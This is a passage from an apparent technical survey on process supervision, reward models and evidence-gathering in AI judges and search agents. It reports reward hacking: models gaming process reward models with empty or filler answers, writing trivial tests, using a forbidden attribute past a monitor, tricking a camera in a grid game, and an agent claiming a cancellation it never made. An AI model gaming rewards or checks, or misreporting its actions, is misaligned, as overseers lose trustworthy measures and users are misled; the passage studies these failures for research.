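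Showing the judge the steps made no measurable difference to how well it caught faults that change the reply, and no combination reliably caught invented promises. In one run, the agent told the customer that it had cancelled a subscription, although the record mentioned no subscription. The step-checking judge found that all six steps followed the procedure and passed the run with a stated confidence of 0.92. The test contains only four invented sentences. The judge caught one of them, an apology that offered a voucher, all eight times, but caught the other three only once in 42 runs. A majority vote of three attempts did not help, because in most of the missed cases none of the three flagged the run. The judge missed these sentences even though it was given the procedure, which tells the agent to assert only what the observations support. A developer who needs the reply checked against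 the evidence may have to make that a separate task.

Planted faults may also be easier to detect than natural ones. Mohammadi had the 14-billion-parameter model handle 60 refund-desk cases itself. The programmed checks found 13 bad runs, and in all of them the agent had stopped too early. The step-checking judge flagged only 6 of these 13, compared with 44 of the 50 planted early stops. In the 7 it passed, the agent had stopped after looking up the order and written a reply that read as if the case were resolved.

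These figures come from one simulated desk and two small models, and a stronger judge might well catch more of the promises. But the zero for unchanged replies holds, on average, for any judge that reads only the request and the reply.

Checking the written steps helps only to the extent that they reflect what the model did. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), a study of science benchmarks, conjectures that rewarding a matching final answer encourages models to guess an answer and then verify it. Guessing earns more reward than giving up, and a correct guess earns as much as a correct derivation. The paper proposes penalizing the process too. But *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) describes cases where the written reasoning is a plausible fabrication that hides a shortcut. A step checker that relies on the text would approve that reasoning.

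### Step scores that rise while accuracy falls

Step rewards usually come from a learned model, called a process reward model (PRM), which can reward steps that only look right. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on problems from the 2024 AIME competition, with a PRM's score as the only reward. They compared two PRMs.

Skywork's 1.5-billion-parameter PRM estimates the chance that a solution will succeed. When a model was trained with this PRM as the reward, its average score rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, but its accuracy peaked at 3% to 4%. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B looks for the first wrong step, and a solution's score is its lowest step score. Training against it raised the reward to the maximum of 1.0 within 100 training steps, and accuracy fell to zero. The model had learned to respond to every problem with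 "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

That sentence contains no error, so a PRM that detects errors has nothing to penalize. The sentence is an extreme version of attempt D at the Acme claim, which stopped early. This PRM located errors on ProcessBench better than the one trained on human labels, but it was still not safe to use as a reward.

Tiwari and colleagues tested how much of the increase in Skywork PRM scores came from style. On problems from the 2025 competition, solutions averaged 0.246 before training and 0.641 afterwards. When another model reworded the trained model's solutions without changing the mathematics, the average fell to 0.472. Wording therefore accounted for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. The rest of the gain remained after rewording, but that doesn't show that the reasoning improved, since accuracy on the training problems had barely changed.

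The problems were far too hard for such a small model, so training had few correct solutions to reinforce and reward hacking was probably more likely. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) found the same failure with easier problems and a stronger model. They trained a PRM on the human labels in PRM800K, then used that PRM to train a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on about 8,000 problems.

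The main finding is that training can fail when it credits each step with the sum of its own score and all later ones, which is the usual method. Suppose a solution has two sensible planning steps that score 0.9 each, followed by a wrong calculation that scores −0.5. The credits are 1.3, 0.4 and −0.5, so training encourages the planning and discourages the attempt to calculate. In the experiment, the model learned to write planning steps without solving the problem. Training broke down at training step 25, and by step 80 average accuracy on five mathematics tests had fallen from 39.5% before training to about 30%.

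Cheng and colleagues instead give every step up to and including the worst one that step's score, and give later steps nothing. All three steps in the example then get −0.5. With this rule, PRM scores alone worked as well as checking the final answers, with the individual test scores averaging 48.3% for either reward. On one of the tests, training with the PRM reached a given accuracy in about 30% of the steps needed when checking final answers.

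The new rule postponed reward hacking but did not prevent it. At training step 270, the PRM's score jumped while the number of correct answers fell sharply. The model had begun to answer problems with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing. Cheng and colleagues explain that the PRM scores each step using only the text so far, so its score cannot reflect that no solution follows.

Adding up step scores can reward a model for writing more of whatever scores well, while using only the lowest score lets it do well by writing almost nothing. Neither method checks whether the steps solve the problem. Cheng and colleagues also checked final answers on a tenth of the problems, which kept training stable and raised average accuracy to 53.3%. Nearly all of that gain came from the AMC 2023 competition, where accuracy rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. With two other starting models, combining step scores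 with final-answer checks beat using either alone by two to four points.

Even the mixture failed when the step scores had double the weight. At training step 361, the model began producing long, highly repetitive responses that the answer checker accepted as correct. The PRM did not penalize the repetition either, because its training data contained nothing similar. The model's training collapsed four steps later.

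### Rewarding a property of the reasoning

Some rewards apply to the reasoning without judging whether it is sound. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem with one such reward, which the Indian company Gnani.AI encountered while developing a model for English and eight Indian languages. In a research branch it did not release, the team trained a judge to compare two responses, then used the judge's verdicts to train the main model. The judge read only the finished responses, not the reasoning behind them, so the length of the reasoning drifted.

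To control the length, the team added a bonus for the shortest reasoning. Average reasoning length fell from 6,020 characters to zero while the judge's score rose, so the score alone made training look successful.

The team next set a target length and penalized reasoning that was shorter or longer. This still cut reasoning by 60%, and the model lost more than 25 points on AIME problems. The reasoning had been useful in ways that the judge's score did not measure. The final version penalizes only reasoning that exceeds a generous limit. Raj and colleagues conclude that a model will push a property to its extreme if doing so is rewarded and the property is easy to change. They recommend setting a limit on such properties instead of rewarding them.

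Training on the judge's verdicts also affected the style of the model's answers. The judge had favoured a conversational style, and the model carried it over to tests that ask for a short phrase copied from a passage. It often found the right phrase but wrapped it in a sentence, and its scores on these tests fell by 24 to 38 points.

### The safety case for supervising process

AI safety researchers argued for process supervision before most of these experiments took place. In 2022 Stuhlmüller and Byun made the case on behalf of Ought, a research organization building an AI research assistant. They observed that people often trust a plan before seeing its result. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and how it would unfold, not because they had watched similar telescopes succeed.

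Proponents of process supervision argue that many important tasks have no outcome data to train on. For example, rewarding a thirty-year forecast for its accuracy would mean waiting thirty years. But if people can break such a task into short steps that make sense on their own, they can demonstrate and grade those steps. One of the proponents' examples is judging whether iron supplements would help a particular person. The steps are to clarify the question, search for studies, check each study's relevance and risk of bias, and combine the studies that pass.

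They also expect capable systems to exploit outcome measures. Training a system to make results look good favors corrupting the measurement whenever that is easier than producing good results. There is less of this pressure when people choose each component for reasons they understand.

Finally, Stuhlmüller and Byun think that whichever approach becomes established will be hard to replace. Training a whole system on one measure nearly always improves that measure, but it also changes what the components do, until nobody can interpret them separately. They admit that outcome-based training has the better record in machine learning, since systems trained as a whole replaced more structured ones in both vision and language. The turn to checkable answers in 2025 continued that pattern.

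Uesato and colleagues gave similar reasons for their experiments on arithmetic. If a developer trains an assistant to maximize a user's total satisfaction over many conversations, the assistant could score higher by changing what the user wants to something easier to satisfy. If the user instead rates each action on its own, an action might still influence the user's preferences, but it would get no credit for any higher ratings that followed. Developers could try to penalize such influence, but they can only penalize the cases they notice.

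### Approval instead of later results

In *MONA* (short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) turned this argument into a training method and tested it at Google DeepMind. The method targets multi-step reward hacking, where an early action makes a later reward easier to obtain.

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with its own reward and the rewards that follow. In simplified form, it chooses the action a_t in situation s_t to maximize

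$$r(s_t,a_t) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=t+1}^{T} r(s_j,a_j)\Big]$$

MONA drops the later rewards. It maximizes

$$r^{I}(s_t,a_t) + r^{A}(s_t,a_t)$$

where r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is an overseer's approval, meaning the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The model can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that the overseer expects to be useful.

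In one experiment, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem, then wrote code and earned a reward if the code passed those tests. It earned a separate reward for writing valid and correct tests, whether or not they covered the whole problem. The model could therefore write correct but trivial tests and pass them with poor code.

Suppose, for example, that thorough and trivial tests both earn a reward of 0.9 for correctness, and the code then passes 60% of the thorough tests or all of the trivial ones. Ordinary training adds the pass rate to the reward for writing the tests, so thorough tests total 1.5 and trivial ones 1.9. MONA gives both 0.9, so it provides no reason to prefer the trivial tests.

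The results fit this account. Over ten runs of each method, ordinary training got more reward than MONA but produced code that did worse on thorough tests the model had never seen. Both methods used the same rewards for each step, so step-level feedback was not enough to prevent the hacking, which depended on whether later rewards influenced earlier steps. The set-up was artificial in one way: the researchers instructed the model to act as a bad programmer, because it was already too good at these problems for training to improve it much.

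In a second experiment, a model had to decide on loan applications without using the applicant's nationality, in a dataset where using it would improve the score. After ordinary training, the model's decisions depended on nationality despite a monitor meant to prevent this. After training with MONA, they did not, and the model scored about as well as possible without that information.

The last experiment was a simple grid game in which an agent was supposed to push one block into a hole. A camera ended the game when it saw a block go in. Agents that took enough future reward into account learned to put one block in front of the camera and score twice, while agents trained with MONA pushed in a single block. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the fully short-sighted agent solved the task less reliably. Letting it look a few steps ahead restored good performance without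 the cheating, even with large errors.

Not every step label offers this protection. When Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's approval in the loan task with the result a fixed copy of a model got by completing the task, the decisions again depended on nationality. Monte Carlo labels have the same weakness because they also depend on how the attempt turns out, and Farquhar and colleagues rule them out as a source of approval. The process version of GRPO also lacks this protection, since it credits each step with the scores of later ones. The solver that Uesato and colleagues trained with a PRM was closer to MONA. It generated 96 candidates for each step, and training kept the one the PRM scored highest, regardless of what followed.

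The safety argument therefore applies to a narrower form of process supervision than the term usually covers. Under this form, an overseer would approve a judge's search because they expect it to be informative, not because the final verdict turned out to be right.

### Replies to the safety case

An overseer can approve a plausible step that is worse than the alternative. Under MONA, the model still has an incentive to make an action look promising, and Farquhar and colleagues say that the method does not prevent single-step hacks. In the programming task, for instance, the model could write code that recognizes the expected test cases and returns the stored answers. Farquhar and colleagues suggest making each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate, which assumes that a sequence of acceptable steps will not hide a harmful plan. The experiments with PRMs also show that a learned overseer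 can approve an empty solution.

Capability may also suffer. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol with the help of Move 37, which experts at first took for a mistake and a human overseer would probably not have approved. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA will almost by definition earn less of the measured reward than ordinary training. They did not recommend it for the systems of January 2025, preferring better monitoring. They think it is useful for tasks where outcome measures are unreliable and an undetected failure would be serious.

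Uesato and colleagues note that process supervision can also require more expertise than outcome supervision. A developer can train a system to design computer chips by measuring the power consumption and area of the result, whereas approving each design decision requires detailed knowledge of chip layout. One reader of Ought's essay replied that people's limited time for supervision might be better spent specifying the desired outcome more carefully. Another doubted that developers would keep a system's parts separately understandable if training the whole system on one measure would improve its results.

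Process supervision of a language model usually means supervising the reasoning it writes. Uesato and colleagues caution that this reasoning does not necessarily represent the computation that produced the answer. Training on written reasoning can also make it less informative about what the model is doing.

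## Why do interactive tasks tie evidence gathering to reasoning?

In an interactive task, outcome supervision gives a judge a single reward for both finding evidence and drawing the right conclusion from it. The judge earns nothing if it searches well but misreads the result, or if it reads carefully but its search turned up nothing useful. The reward for improving either skill therefore depends on how good the judge already is at the other.

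### What each skill is worth

Suppose a judge checks many claims, each of which turns on one decisive piece of evidence, as the Acme claim turns on the passage about Alder. The judge finds that evidence with probability f. Its verdict is right with probability r when it has the evidence and with probability g when it doesn't. Its accuracy is

$$\text{accuracy} = fr + (1-f)g = g + f(r-g)$$

Raising f by one percentage point adds r − g of a point to accuracy, and raising r by one point adds f of a point. Better searching therefore improves accuracy more when the judge is also good at reading what it finds, and the reverse is true too.

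Two judges can be equally accurate but need opposite kinds of training. In this invented example, both guess between two verdicts when they lack the evidence, so g is 0.5.

| Judge | Finds the evidence (f) | Right when it has it (r) | Accuracy | Accuracy with perfect reading | Accuracy with perfect searching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reader | 60% | 95% | 77% | 80% | 95% |
| Thorough searcher | 95% | 78.4% | 77% | 97.5% | 78.4% |

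Perfect reading would add 3 points to the careful reader's accuracy, while perfect searching would add 18. For the thorough searcher, perfect reading would add 20.5 points and perfect searching would add 1.4. A developer who sees only the 77% cannot tell which skill to improve.

A judge that is weak at both skills has a harder time improving. Suppose it finds the evidence 20% of the time, reads it correctly 60% of the time, and is right half the time when it doesn't find it. Its accuracy is 52%. Finding the evidence 40% of the time would add 2 percentage points, and reading it correctly 80% of the time would add 4, but doing both would add 10. Training improves the judge in small steps, and the reward for improving one skill depends on the current level of the other, so early progress on either one brings little reward.

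A small reward for gathering evidence is also hard to detect because verdicts can be right or wrong by luck. If accuracy is 95% with the evidence (r) and 50% without it (g), the expected difference reaches two standard errors after about six attempts of each kind. If r is 60%, it takes about 200 of each.

The judge can also raise its accuracy by guessing better, for instance by learning which kinds of claim in the training set are usually false. Raising g by one point raises accuracy by 1 − f points, so better guessing helps most when the judge rarely finds evidence. It also shrinks r − g, which further reduces the reward for searching. Judges are especially prone to this problem because a guess between two verdicts is already right half the time, so r − g can't exceed 0.5. The difference can approach 1 on open questions, where a blind guess almost always fails.

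The formula is a simplification, because evidence often comes in several pieces and a judge may find it mostly on claims that were easy to judge anyway. But researchers had seen the same dependence in working systems before anyone used reinforcement learning to train language models to search.

### Two earlier versions of the problem

Guu, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *REALM*, trained a language model to fill in missing words with the help of documents that it retrieved from a collection such as Wikipedia. For each document z, training changes the retriever's relevance score in proportion to

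$$\left[\frac{p(y \mid z,x)}{p(y \mid x)} - 1\right] p(z \mid x)$$

where x is the sentence with a gap and y is the missing word. The probability p(z|x) is the retriever's chance of choosing the document, p(y|z,x) is the chance of filling the gap correctly with it, and p(y|x) is the average of that chance over all the documents the retriever might choose. Suppose the average is 0.2, and a document that the retriever picks 10% of the time raises it to 0.6. The multiplier is then (3 − 1) × 0.1 = 0.2, and the document's score goes up. This is close to rewarding a search by r − g, since a document gains only if it does better than expected.

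If the reader, the part of the model that reads the documents, ignores them, no document changes the prediction and every multiplier is zero. Training can reach this state through what Guu and colleagues call a "vicious cycle". An untrained retriever returns irrelevant documents, the reader learns to ignore them, and the retriever then gets no useful signal. They avoided this by first training the retriever on a simpler task, finding the document a given sentence came from.

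*Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices* (Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) describes a "chicken-and-egg problem" in agents that explore an unfamiliar environment before performing a task there. In the paper's example, a robot cook has a reason to look for ingredients only if it can cook with them, but it can learn to cook only if it finds them.

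Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues analysed a simple game in which one exploratory action reveals which later action will earn a reward, and the others reveal nothing. At first the agent doesn't know how to use the clue, so the revealing action looks worthless. The agent rarely takes it and gets little practice at using the clue. They proved that, in this kind of game, rewarding exploration separately for the information it gains reduces the number of attempts the agent needs by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task.

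The problem also appeared in one of their grid worlds, where coloured buses led to unknown destinations and a map revealed where each one went. After a million steps, two methods that learned exploration only from the final reward had not learned to consult the map. They walked to the goal and scored no better than an agent that never explored.

### Information self-locking in language models

Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents*, found a similar problem when they trained language models to ask questions. They call gathering evidence "action selection" and using it "belief tracking". Outcome-based training leaves a model asking uninformative questions and making poor use of the answers, which they call "information self-locking".

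In one interactive task, the model has to work out a user's taste in films. It picks two films and a few of their attributes, and asks which film the user prefers on those attributes alone. If one film is better on all of them, the answer is obvious and the model learns nothing from it. In another task, MediQ, the model gets a short description of a patient and a medical question with four possible answers. It interviews the patient, who is simulated by another language model, before choosing an answer.

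Zou and colleagues tracked evidence gathering by recording whether each film comparison involved a real trade-off and how many new clinical facts each medical question brought out. They tracked evidence use by having the model state its current estimate after every reply, then measuring how much closer the estimate moved to the user's true taste in films, or how much the right medical answer gained relative to the strongest alternative.

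Training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, using PPO with a reward for the final result only increased that reward on both tasks. But evidence use improved only a little, and evidence gathering levelled off or got worse.

To find out why better questions were not earning more reward, the team held the questions and replies fixed and changed only how the replies were interpreted. They replaced the model's own updates with rules written by people or updates from a stronger reasoning model. The informativeness of the questions then correlated much more strongly with the reward. This is good evidence that poor interpretation of replies hides the value of good questions. It doesn't show that a model that interpreted replies better would have learned to ask better questions, since the team did not retrain it that way.

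To measure how much the model relied on the patient's replies, the team also replaced every reply in MediQ with "Unknown" and compared accuracy before and after reinforcement learning.

| | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with real replies | 41.25% | 61.00% | +19.75 |
| Accuracy with every reply "Unknown" | 30.50% | 55.50% | +25.00 |
| Difference made by the replies | 10.75 | 5.50 | −5.25 |

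In the formula, accuracy without replies is an estimate of g, and the difference in accuracy that the replies make is an estimate of f(r − g). Training raised g by 25 points and roughly halved the contribution of the interview. The model had become much better at answering from the initial description, and its accuracy improved less with the patient's replies than without them.

The model also kept to its initial judgment more consistently, with a measure of this rising from 78.7 to 92.8. Some of that increase may be reasonable, because a model whose first judgment is right more often has less reason to change it. The accuracies in this test differ from the paper's main results on MediQ, where the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model went from 39.00% to 50.50%, so the test probably used a different set-up.

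If gathering evidence and using it depend on each other, improving one directly should help the other. Zou and colleagues found that when their method, AREW, gave extra credit only for informative questions, evidence use also improved.

They report a related pattern in a customer-service test, where a 14-billion-parameter model had to fix telephone problems by using its own tools or telling a simulated customer what to do. Outcome training made the model rely more and more on the customer and less on its own tools. That solved some tasks quickly, but tasks that required the model's own tools remained hard. Training settled on the easiest source of reward, though the example involves who carries out the repair as much as who gathers the evidence.

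### How one reward trains two skills

The theory behind self-locking starts from a task with a hidden state, such as the patient's true diagnosis. The judge can't see this state, so it holds a belief b_t, which gives a probability to each possibility. A language model need not store such a list anywhere. The belief is a device for analysing its behaviour. Each turn has three parts:

$$a_t \sim \pi^{\text{as}}(\cdot \mid b_t), \qquad o_t = O(s^{*}, a_t), \qquad b_{t+1} \sim \pi^{\text{bt}}(\cdot \mid b_t, a_t, o_t)$$

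This is the earlier loop of action, observation and update, where the belief b_t is the judge's state and s* is the hidden state. But here the judge also has to learn how to update its belief, and may do it badly.

The probability of a whole trajectory is the product of the probabilities of these parts. Its logarithm is therefore a sum, and the gradient (the direction in which training moves the model's parameters) splits in two:

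$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\Big[R(\tau)\Big(\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \nabla \log \pi^{\text{as}}(a_t \mid b_t) + \sum_{t=0}^{T} \nabla \log \pi^{\text{bt}}(b_t \mid c_t)\Big)\Big]$$

Here T is the number of turns, and c_t is the information the judge had when it formed belief b_t. The environment's replies add no term, because training doesn't change the environment. The first sum adjusts how the judge chooses actions, and the second adjusts how it revises beliefs. The same reward R(τ) multiplies both sums, so if the judge asks the right question but misunderstands the answer, a low reward penalizes the question as well as the misunderstanding.

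Zou and colleagues then define a measure of each skill, based on the probability that a belief gives to the truth:

- I, the informativeness of the judge's actions, is how much this probability would rise on average over the whole interaction if a perfect reasoner interpreted the observations. If four diagnoses are equally likely and a question rules out two wrong ones, the probability of the true one goes from 0.25 to 0.5, which contributes 0.25.
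- C, the judge's ability to use evidence, is the average total of all the upward moves in the probability that the judge itself gives to the truth. Downward moves don't count, so a judge that keeps changing its mind can score higher than it deserves.

Their main theorem applies when both measures are below fixed thresholds. It limits how much each skill can gain from one training update of that skill:

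$$\Delta I \le \eta\,\alpha\, C + o(\eta)$$

$$\Delta C \le \eta\,(\beta_I I + \beta_C C) + o(\eta)$$

where η is the size of the update, α, β_I and β_C are positive constants that depend on the task, and o(η) stands for terms that become negligible when updates are small. The gain in evidence gathering is limited by the judge's current ability to use evidence. The gain in evidence use is limited by both skills together.

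A judge can improve somewhat at reading by making better use of the evidence it already sees, which is why C appears in the limit for reading. The limit for evidence gathering has no such term. The signal that improves gathering comes entirely through the reader, much as the value of f in the simple formula comes entirely through r − g. Zou and colleagues suggest that this asymmetry explains why evidence use often improves early in training and then stalls.

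The limits also imply a minimum time to escape. If η is small and evidence use starts no higher than informativeness, leaving the low-skill region takes at least about

$$K \approx \frac{1}{\eta m}\ln\frac{\varepsilon}{I_0}$$

updates, where I_0 is the starting informativeness, ε is the threshold for evidence use (assumed to be no higher than the one for informativeness) and m is the larger of α and β_I + β_C. With invented values of m = 1, η = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, a judge that starts at 0.01 needs at least 230 updates. One that starts at 0.001 needs at least 460. So the theorem describes a slow start and not a permanent trap, although a training run may well end before the judge gets out.

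### What the theorem assumes

The result depends on several conditions:

- The expected reward rises smoothly with the judge's final confidence in the truth.
- The environment always gives the same reply to the same action.
- The harm that faulty updating does to the judge's belief doesn't depend on which action it took.
- No single action lets the judge absorb much more than its overall ability C would suggest.
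- No belief that the judge can reach opens up much more information than I.
- Small differences in the present belief lead to only proportionate differences later, and gradients stay bounded.

The conditions on single actions and reachable beliefs already assume much of the coupling between evidence gathering and reasoning. Suppose one question in a thousand brings a reply that the judge understands perfectly, and the others teach it nothing. The condition on single actions can then hold only if its constant is about a thousand. That constant is a factor of α, so the limit on evidence gathering becomes too loose to matter. Reinforcement learning often makes progress through lucky discoveries of this kind.

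The condition on harmful updating is also doubtful for a judge that searches documents, because a misleading article can harm its judgment more than a search that returns nothing.

The theorem covers updates to each skill separately. In a language model, both skills use the same parameters, so training one may help or harm the other in ways the theorem doesn't cover. The theorem also limits only how much each skill can improve, and Zou and colleagues state that either skill may still decline or fluctuate.

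However, the theorem assumes that training uses each skill's exact advantage, averaged over every possible trajectory, which favors outcome supervision. Real training estimates the advantage from a few noisy rollouts, so a weak signal is even harder to follow.

### When finding the evidence is penalized

GRPO makes the dependence easy to calculate because it compares several attempts at the same question. *Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) derives how much credit GRPO gives to the attempts that found evidence, meaning those that retrieved at least one passage containing the known answer.

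Take a group of n attempts, each with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Let f be the share of attempts that found evidence, and let r and g be the accuracy of the attempts with and without it, all measured within this group. The nf attempts with evidence have a mean reward of r, so their advantages add up to

$$\frac{nf(r-\mu)}{\sigma}$$

where μ and σ are, as before, the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. The mean is μ = fr + (1 − f)g, which is the accuracy formula again. Substituting it gives r − μ = (1 − f)(r − g), and therefore

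$$\sum_{\text{with evidence}} A_i = \frac{n f (1-f)}{\sigma}\,(r-g)$$

Liu, Chen and colleagues call r − g the grounding gap. Attempts without evidence get the same total as attempts with evidence, but with the opposite sign. The factors multiplying the gap are positive when the group contains both kinds of attempt and both right and wrong answers, so the sign of the gap determines which kind of attempt training favours.

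Consider ten attempts at one question, five of which found the evidence.

| Right with evidence | Right without evidence | Grounding gap | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer | Total for attempts with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | +0.6 | +0.65 | −1.53 | +3.27 |
| 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | +0.2 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +1.00 |
| 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | −0.2 | +0.65 | −1.53 | −1.09 |

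In the last row, the judge reads the evidence no worse than in the row above, but it guesses better when it hasn't found the evidence. So, on balance, GRPO now penalizes the attempts that found it.

Both ways of closing the gap between r and g occur in real rollouts. Asked the colour of the cue ball in pool, one model retrieved a passage that mentions white cue balls but answered "red", apparently because the retrieved passages also described red balls and a cue ball with red spots. This kind of misreading lowers r. Asked which way the Earth orbits the Sun, the same model retrieved articles that never give the direction and correctly answered "counterclockwise" from memory, which raises g.

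Successful searches can be penalized even when the total is positive. In the middle row of the table, the total of +1.00 consists of three attempts at +1 and two at −1, so two of the five successful searches count as mistakes. Liu, Chen and colleagues measured how often this happens to a 3-billion-parameter model trained with Search-R1, a 2025 method that teaches a model to alternate between reasoning and searching by rewarding its final answer. At different stages of training, between 38% and 51% of the tokens in searches up to the first useful result belonged to rollouts that ended in a wrong answer.

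Those percentages show how often useful searches occur in rollouts with wrong answers, but not exactly how much those searches were penalized. They include rollouts from groups in which every attempt got the same reward, and such groups provide no training signal for either skill. By the end of the Search-R1 training run, about 75% of groups had identical rewards for every attempt.

The identity adds up advantages over whole rollouts, but how training changes the model's searching also depends on how each token's probability responds. So a negative total makes it likely that training will discourage searching, but doesn't prove it.

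### What happened to Search-R1

If the grounding gap is small, outcome training could make a model more accurate without making it rely more on evidence. Liu, Chen and colleagues checked for this by comparing the 3-billion-parameter model before and after Search-R1 training on seven question sets. Questions in the first three sets in the table mostly need a single fact, while those in the other four need several facts combined. The training questions came from Natural Questions and HotpotQA.

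| Question set | Exact-match accuracy | Questions with a useful passage | Correct answers with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 16.2% → 47.2% | 59.9% → 70.3% | 89.3% → 97.4% |
| TriviaQA | 25.8% → 62.7% | 60.2% → 73.6% | 86.1% → 95.5% |
| PopQA | 16.5% → 40.3% | 43.9% → 54.9% | 88.0% → 97.5% |
| HotpotQA | 12.4% → 36.4% | 42.3% → 46.9% | 76.8% → 79.3% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 10.7% → 34.9% | 33.6% → 33.8% | 46.7% → 55.1% |
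| MuSiQue | 4.2% → 12.1% | 25.8% → 21.9% | 88.3% → 71.8% |
| Bamboogle | 12.0% → 28.0% | 35.2% → 19.2% | 84.0% → 42.9% |

Accuracy rose on all seven sets, but the share of correct answers supported by a retrieved passage fell from 84.0% to 42.9% on Bamboogle and from 88.3% to 71.8% on MuSiQue. The model also found useful passages less often on both sets.

Some of the gain in accuracy came from learning to answer in the expected form. Exact match rejects a right answer inside a longer phrase, but the more lenient test used for the evidence column accepts it. The published figures imply that average accuracy on the lenient test rose from about 32% to 39%, while exact match rose from 14% to 37%. Accuracy on the lenient test hardly changed for 2WikiMultiHopQA.

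Bamboogle has only 125 questions, so the percentages can be turned back into counts and put into the accuracy formula.

| Bamboogle, lenient scoring | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Found a useful passage (f) | 44 of 125 (35.2%) | 24 of 125 (19.2%) |
| Right with one (r) | 21 of 44 (47.7%) | 15 of 24 (62.5%) |
| Right without one (g) | 4 of 81 (4.9%) | 20 of 101 (19.8%) |
| Right overall | 25 of 125 (20.0%) | 35 of 125 (28.0%) |

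The model read better and answered better from memory, but it searched less successfully. It gave 16 more correct answers without evidence and 6 fewer with it. With the new values of r and g, it would have answered about 44 questions correctly instead of 35 if it had still found useful passages for 44 questions. The estimate is rough because the extra passages might have belonged to harder questions.

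These results fit the account of Liu, Chen and colleagues, but they support it less strongly than the fall on Bamboogle suggests. The share of supported answers rose on five sets and fell on two, neither of which was in the training data. On the two sets used for training, the model found evidence more often after training, so the penalty for searching did not outweigh its rewards there.

The gap between r and g didn't shrink in the Bamboogle counts either, since it was about 43 points both before and after training. But this gap is across different questions, while the gap in the identity is between attempts at the same question. The two can differ if the model finds evidence mainly on easy questions.

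Model size also seems to matter. When the team trained a 30-billion-parameter model with Search-R1, the supported share rose on all seven sets, including from 86.2% to 93.2% on Bamboogle. A larger model may start out reading well enough to benefit from searching. The two models also differ in design and training algorithm, so size may not be the only cause. The self-locking experiments used models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and neither team tested models close to the strongest of 2026.

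### How well the measurements capture the two skills

Both teams had to use indirect measures. Counting new clinical facts gives a question credit for any new fact it brings out, whether or not that fact bears on the diagnosis. The confidence a model states when prompted may not match what determines its answer. Zou and colleagues checked their measures by having GPT-5 grade both skills on three tasks. GPT-5's scores matched the measures on which training method produced better skills, but often differed greatly from them in size.

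Searching for the known answer in retrieved text works well for names and dates. Liu, Chen and colleagues tried this search on the documents that HotpotQA's creators had marked as evidence. When they left out yes/no questions, the search missed the answer in only 0.04% of cases. They did not measure the opposite error, where a passage contains the right word without supporting the answer.

The test fails on yes/no questions, because a passage can establish that the answer is "yes" without containing the word. Only 3.2% of the training questions were yes/no questions, but nearly all of a judge's verdicts are of this type. For example, no passage about Alder contains the verdict "supported". Measuring the same effect in a judge would require labels for the decisive passages, or another model to decide whether a passage settles the claim.

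### When memory is a legitimate source

A model can search less without getting worse. If it can already answer correctly which way the Earth orbits the Sun, looking it up takes time and adds nothing. A rise in g is a real gain in accuracy, and when g is close to r, the reward for searching should be small because searching helps little.

Both retrieval methods allow for correct answers that don't depend on a retrieved document. REALM includes an empty document among its choices so that training can credit the use of no document when none is needed. Liu, Chen and colleagues search the document collection for the answer itself. If it isn't there, they treat a correct answer from memory as legitimate.

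Whether relying on memory is a fault depends on what the verdict is for. A reader who wants to check a fact-checker's verdict needs the passage behind it, even if the model would have reached the right verdict without it. The model's memory can also be out of date, for example about the recommended dose of a drug.

Training can therefore undervalue searching when the training questions are more familiar than the ones the judge will face later. Suppose r is 0.8, and the judge's memory gives it a g of 0.7 on old claims but only 0.5 on new ones. If f drops from 0.9 to 0.2 during training, accuracy on old claims falls from 79% to 72%, a loss that better guessing could easily hide. On new claims, the same drop takes accuracy from 77% to 56%. Methods such as AREW, Grounded Credit Assignment and DeSA are meant to prevent this by training the two skills with separate signals.

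## When a verdict is wrong, was the search or the reasoning at fault?

A developer who wants to train searching and reasoning separately first has to know which of them is failing, and cannot tell from accuracy alone. Researchers use several tests for this, which sometimes give different answers.

### Ways to locate the fault

Tracing is the test that takes the least work. It needs reference evidence, meaning the passages that human annotators marked as settling the claim, and a record of what the judge read. A program checks whether the reference passages were in the collection, among the search results, and in the text that reached the judge. This shows where any missing passage was lost. If all the passages reached the judge and the verdict is still wrong, more searching would probably not have helped.

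A list of questions can replace reference passages. Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *From Passive to Active Reasoning*, had models interrogate the suspects in invented murder cases. Another model counted how many of the case's key questions could be answered from the conversation so far. This score is separate from whether the interrogating model names the right murderer.

Unlike tracing, which only observes the judge, a complete-evidence test changes the judge's input. The developer runs the judge again with all the reference passages and counts how many wrong verdicts become right.

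In a reader swap, the developer gives the same evidence to a stronger model. Zou and colleagues did something similar when they replaced a model's own belief updates. If the stronger model reaches the right verdict, the evidence was probably sufficient and the original judge misused it. But the stronger model may be able to reach that verdict without the evidence, so the developer should also test it that way. If the stronger model gets the verdict wrong too, the result is ambiguous.

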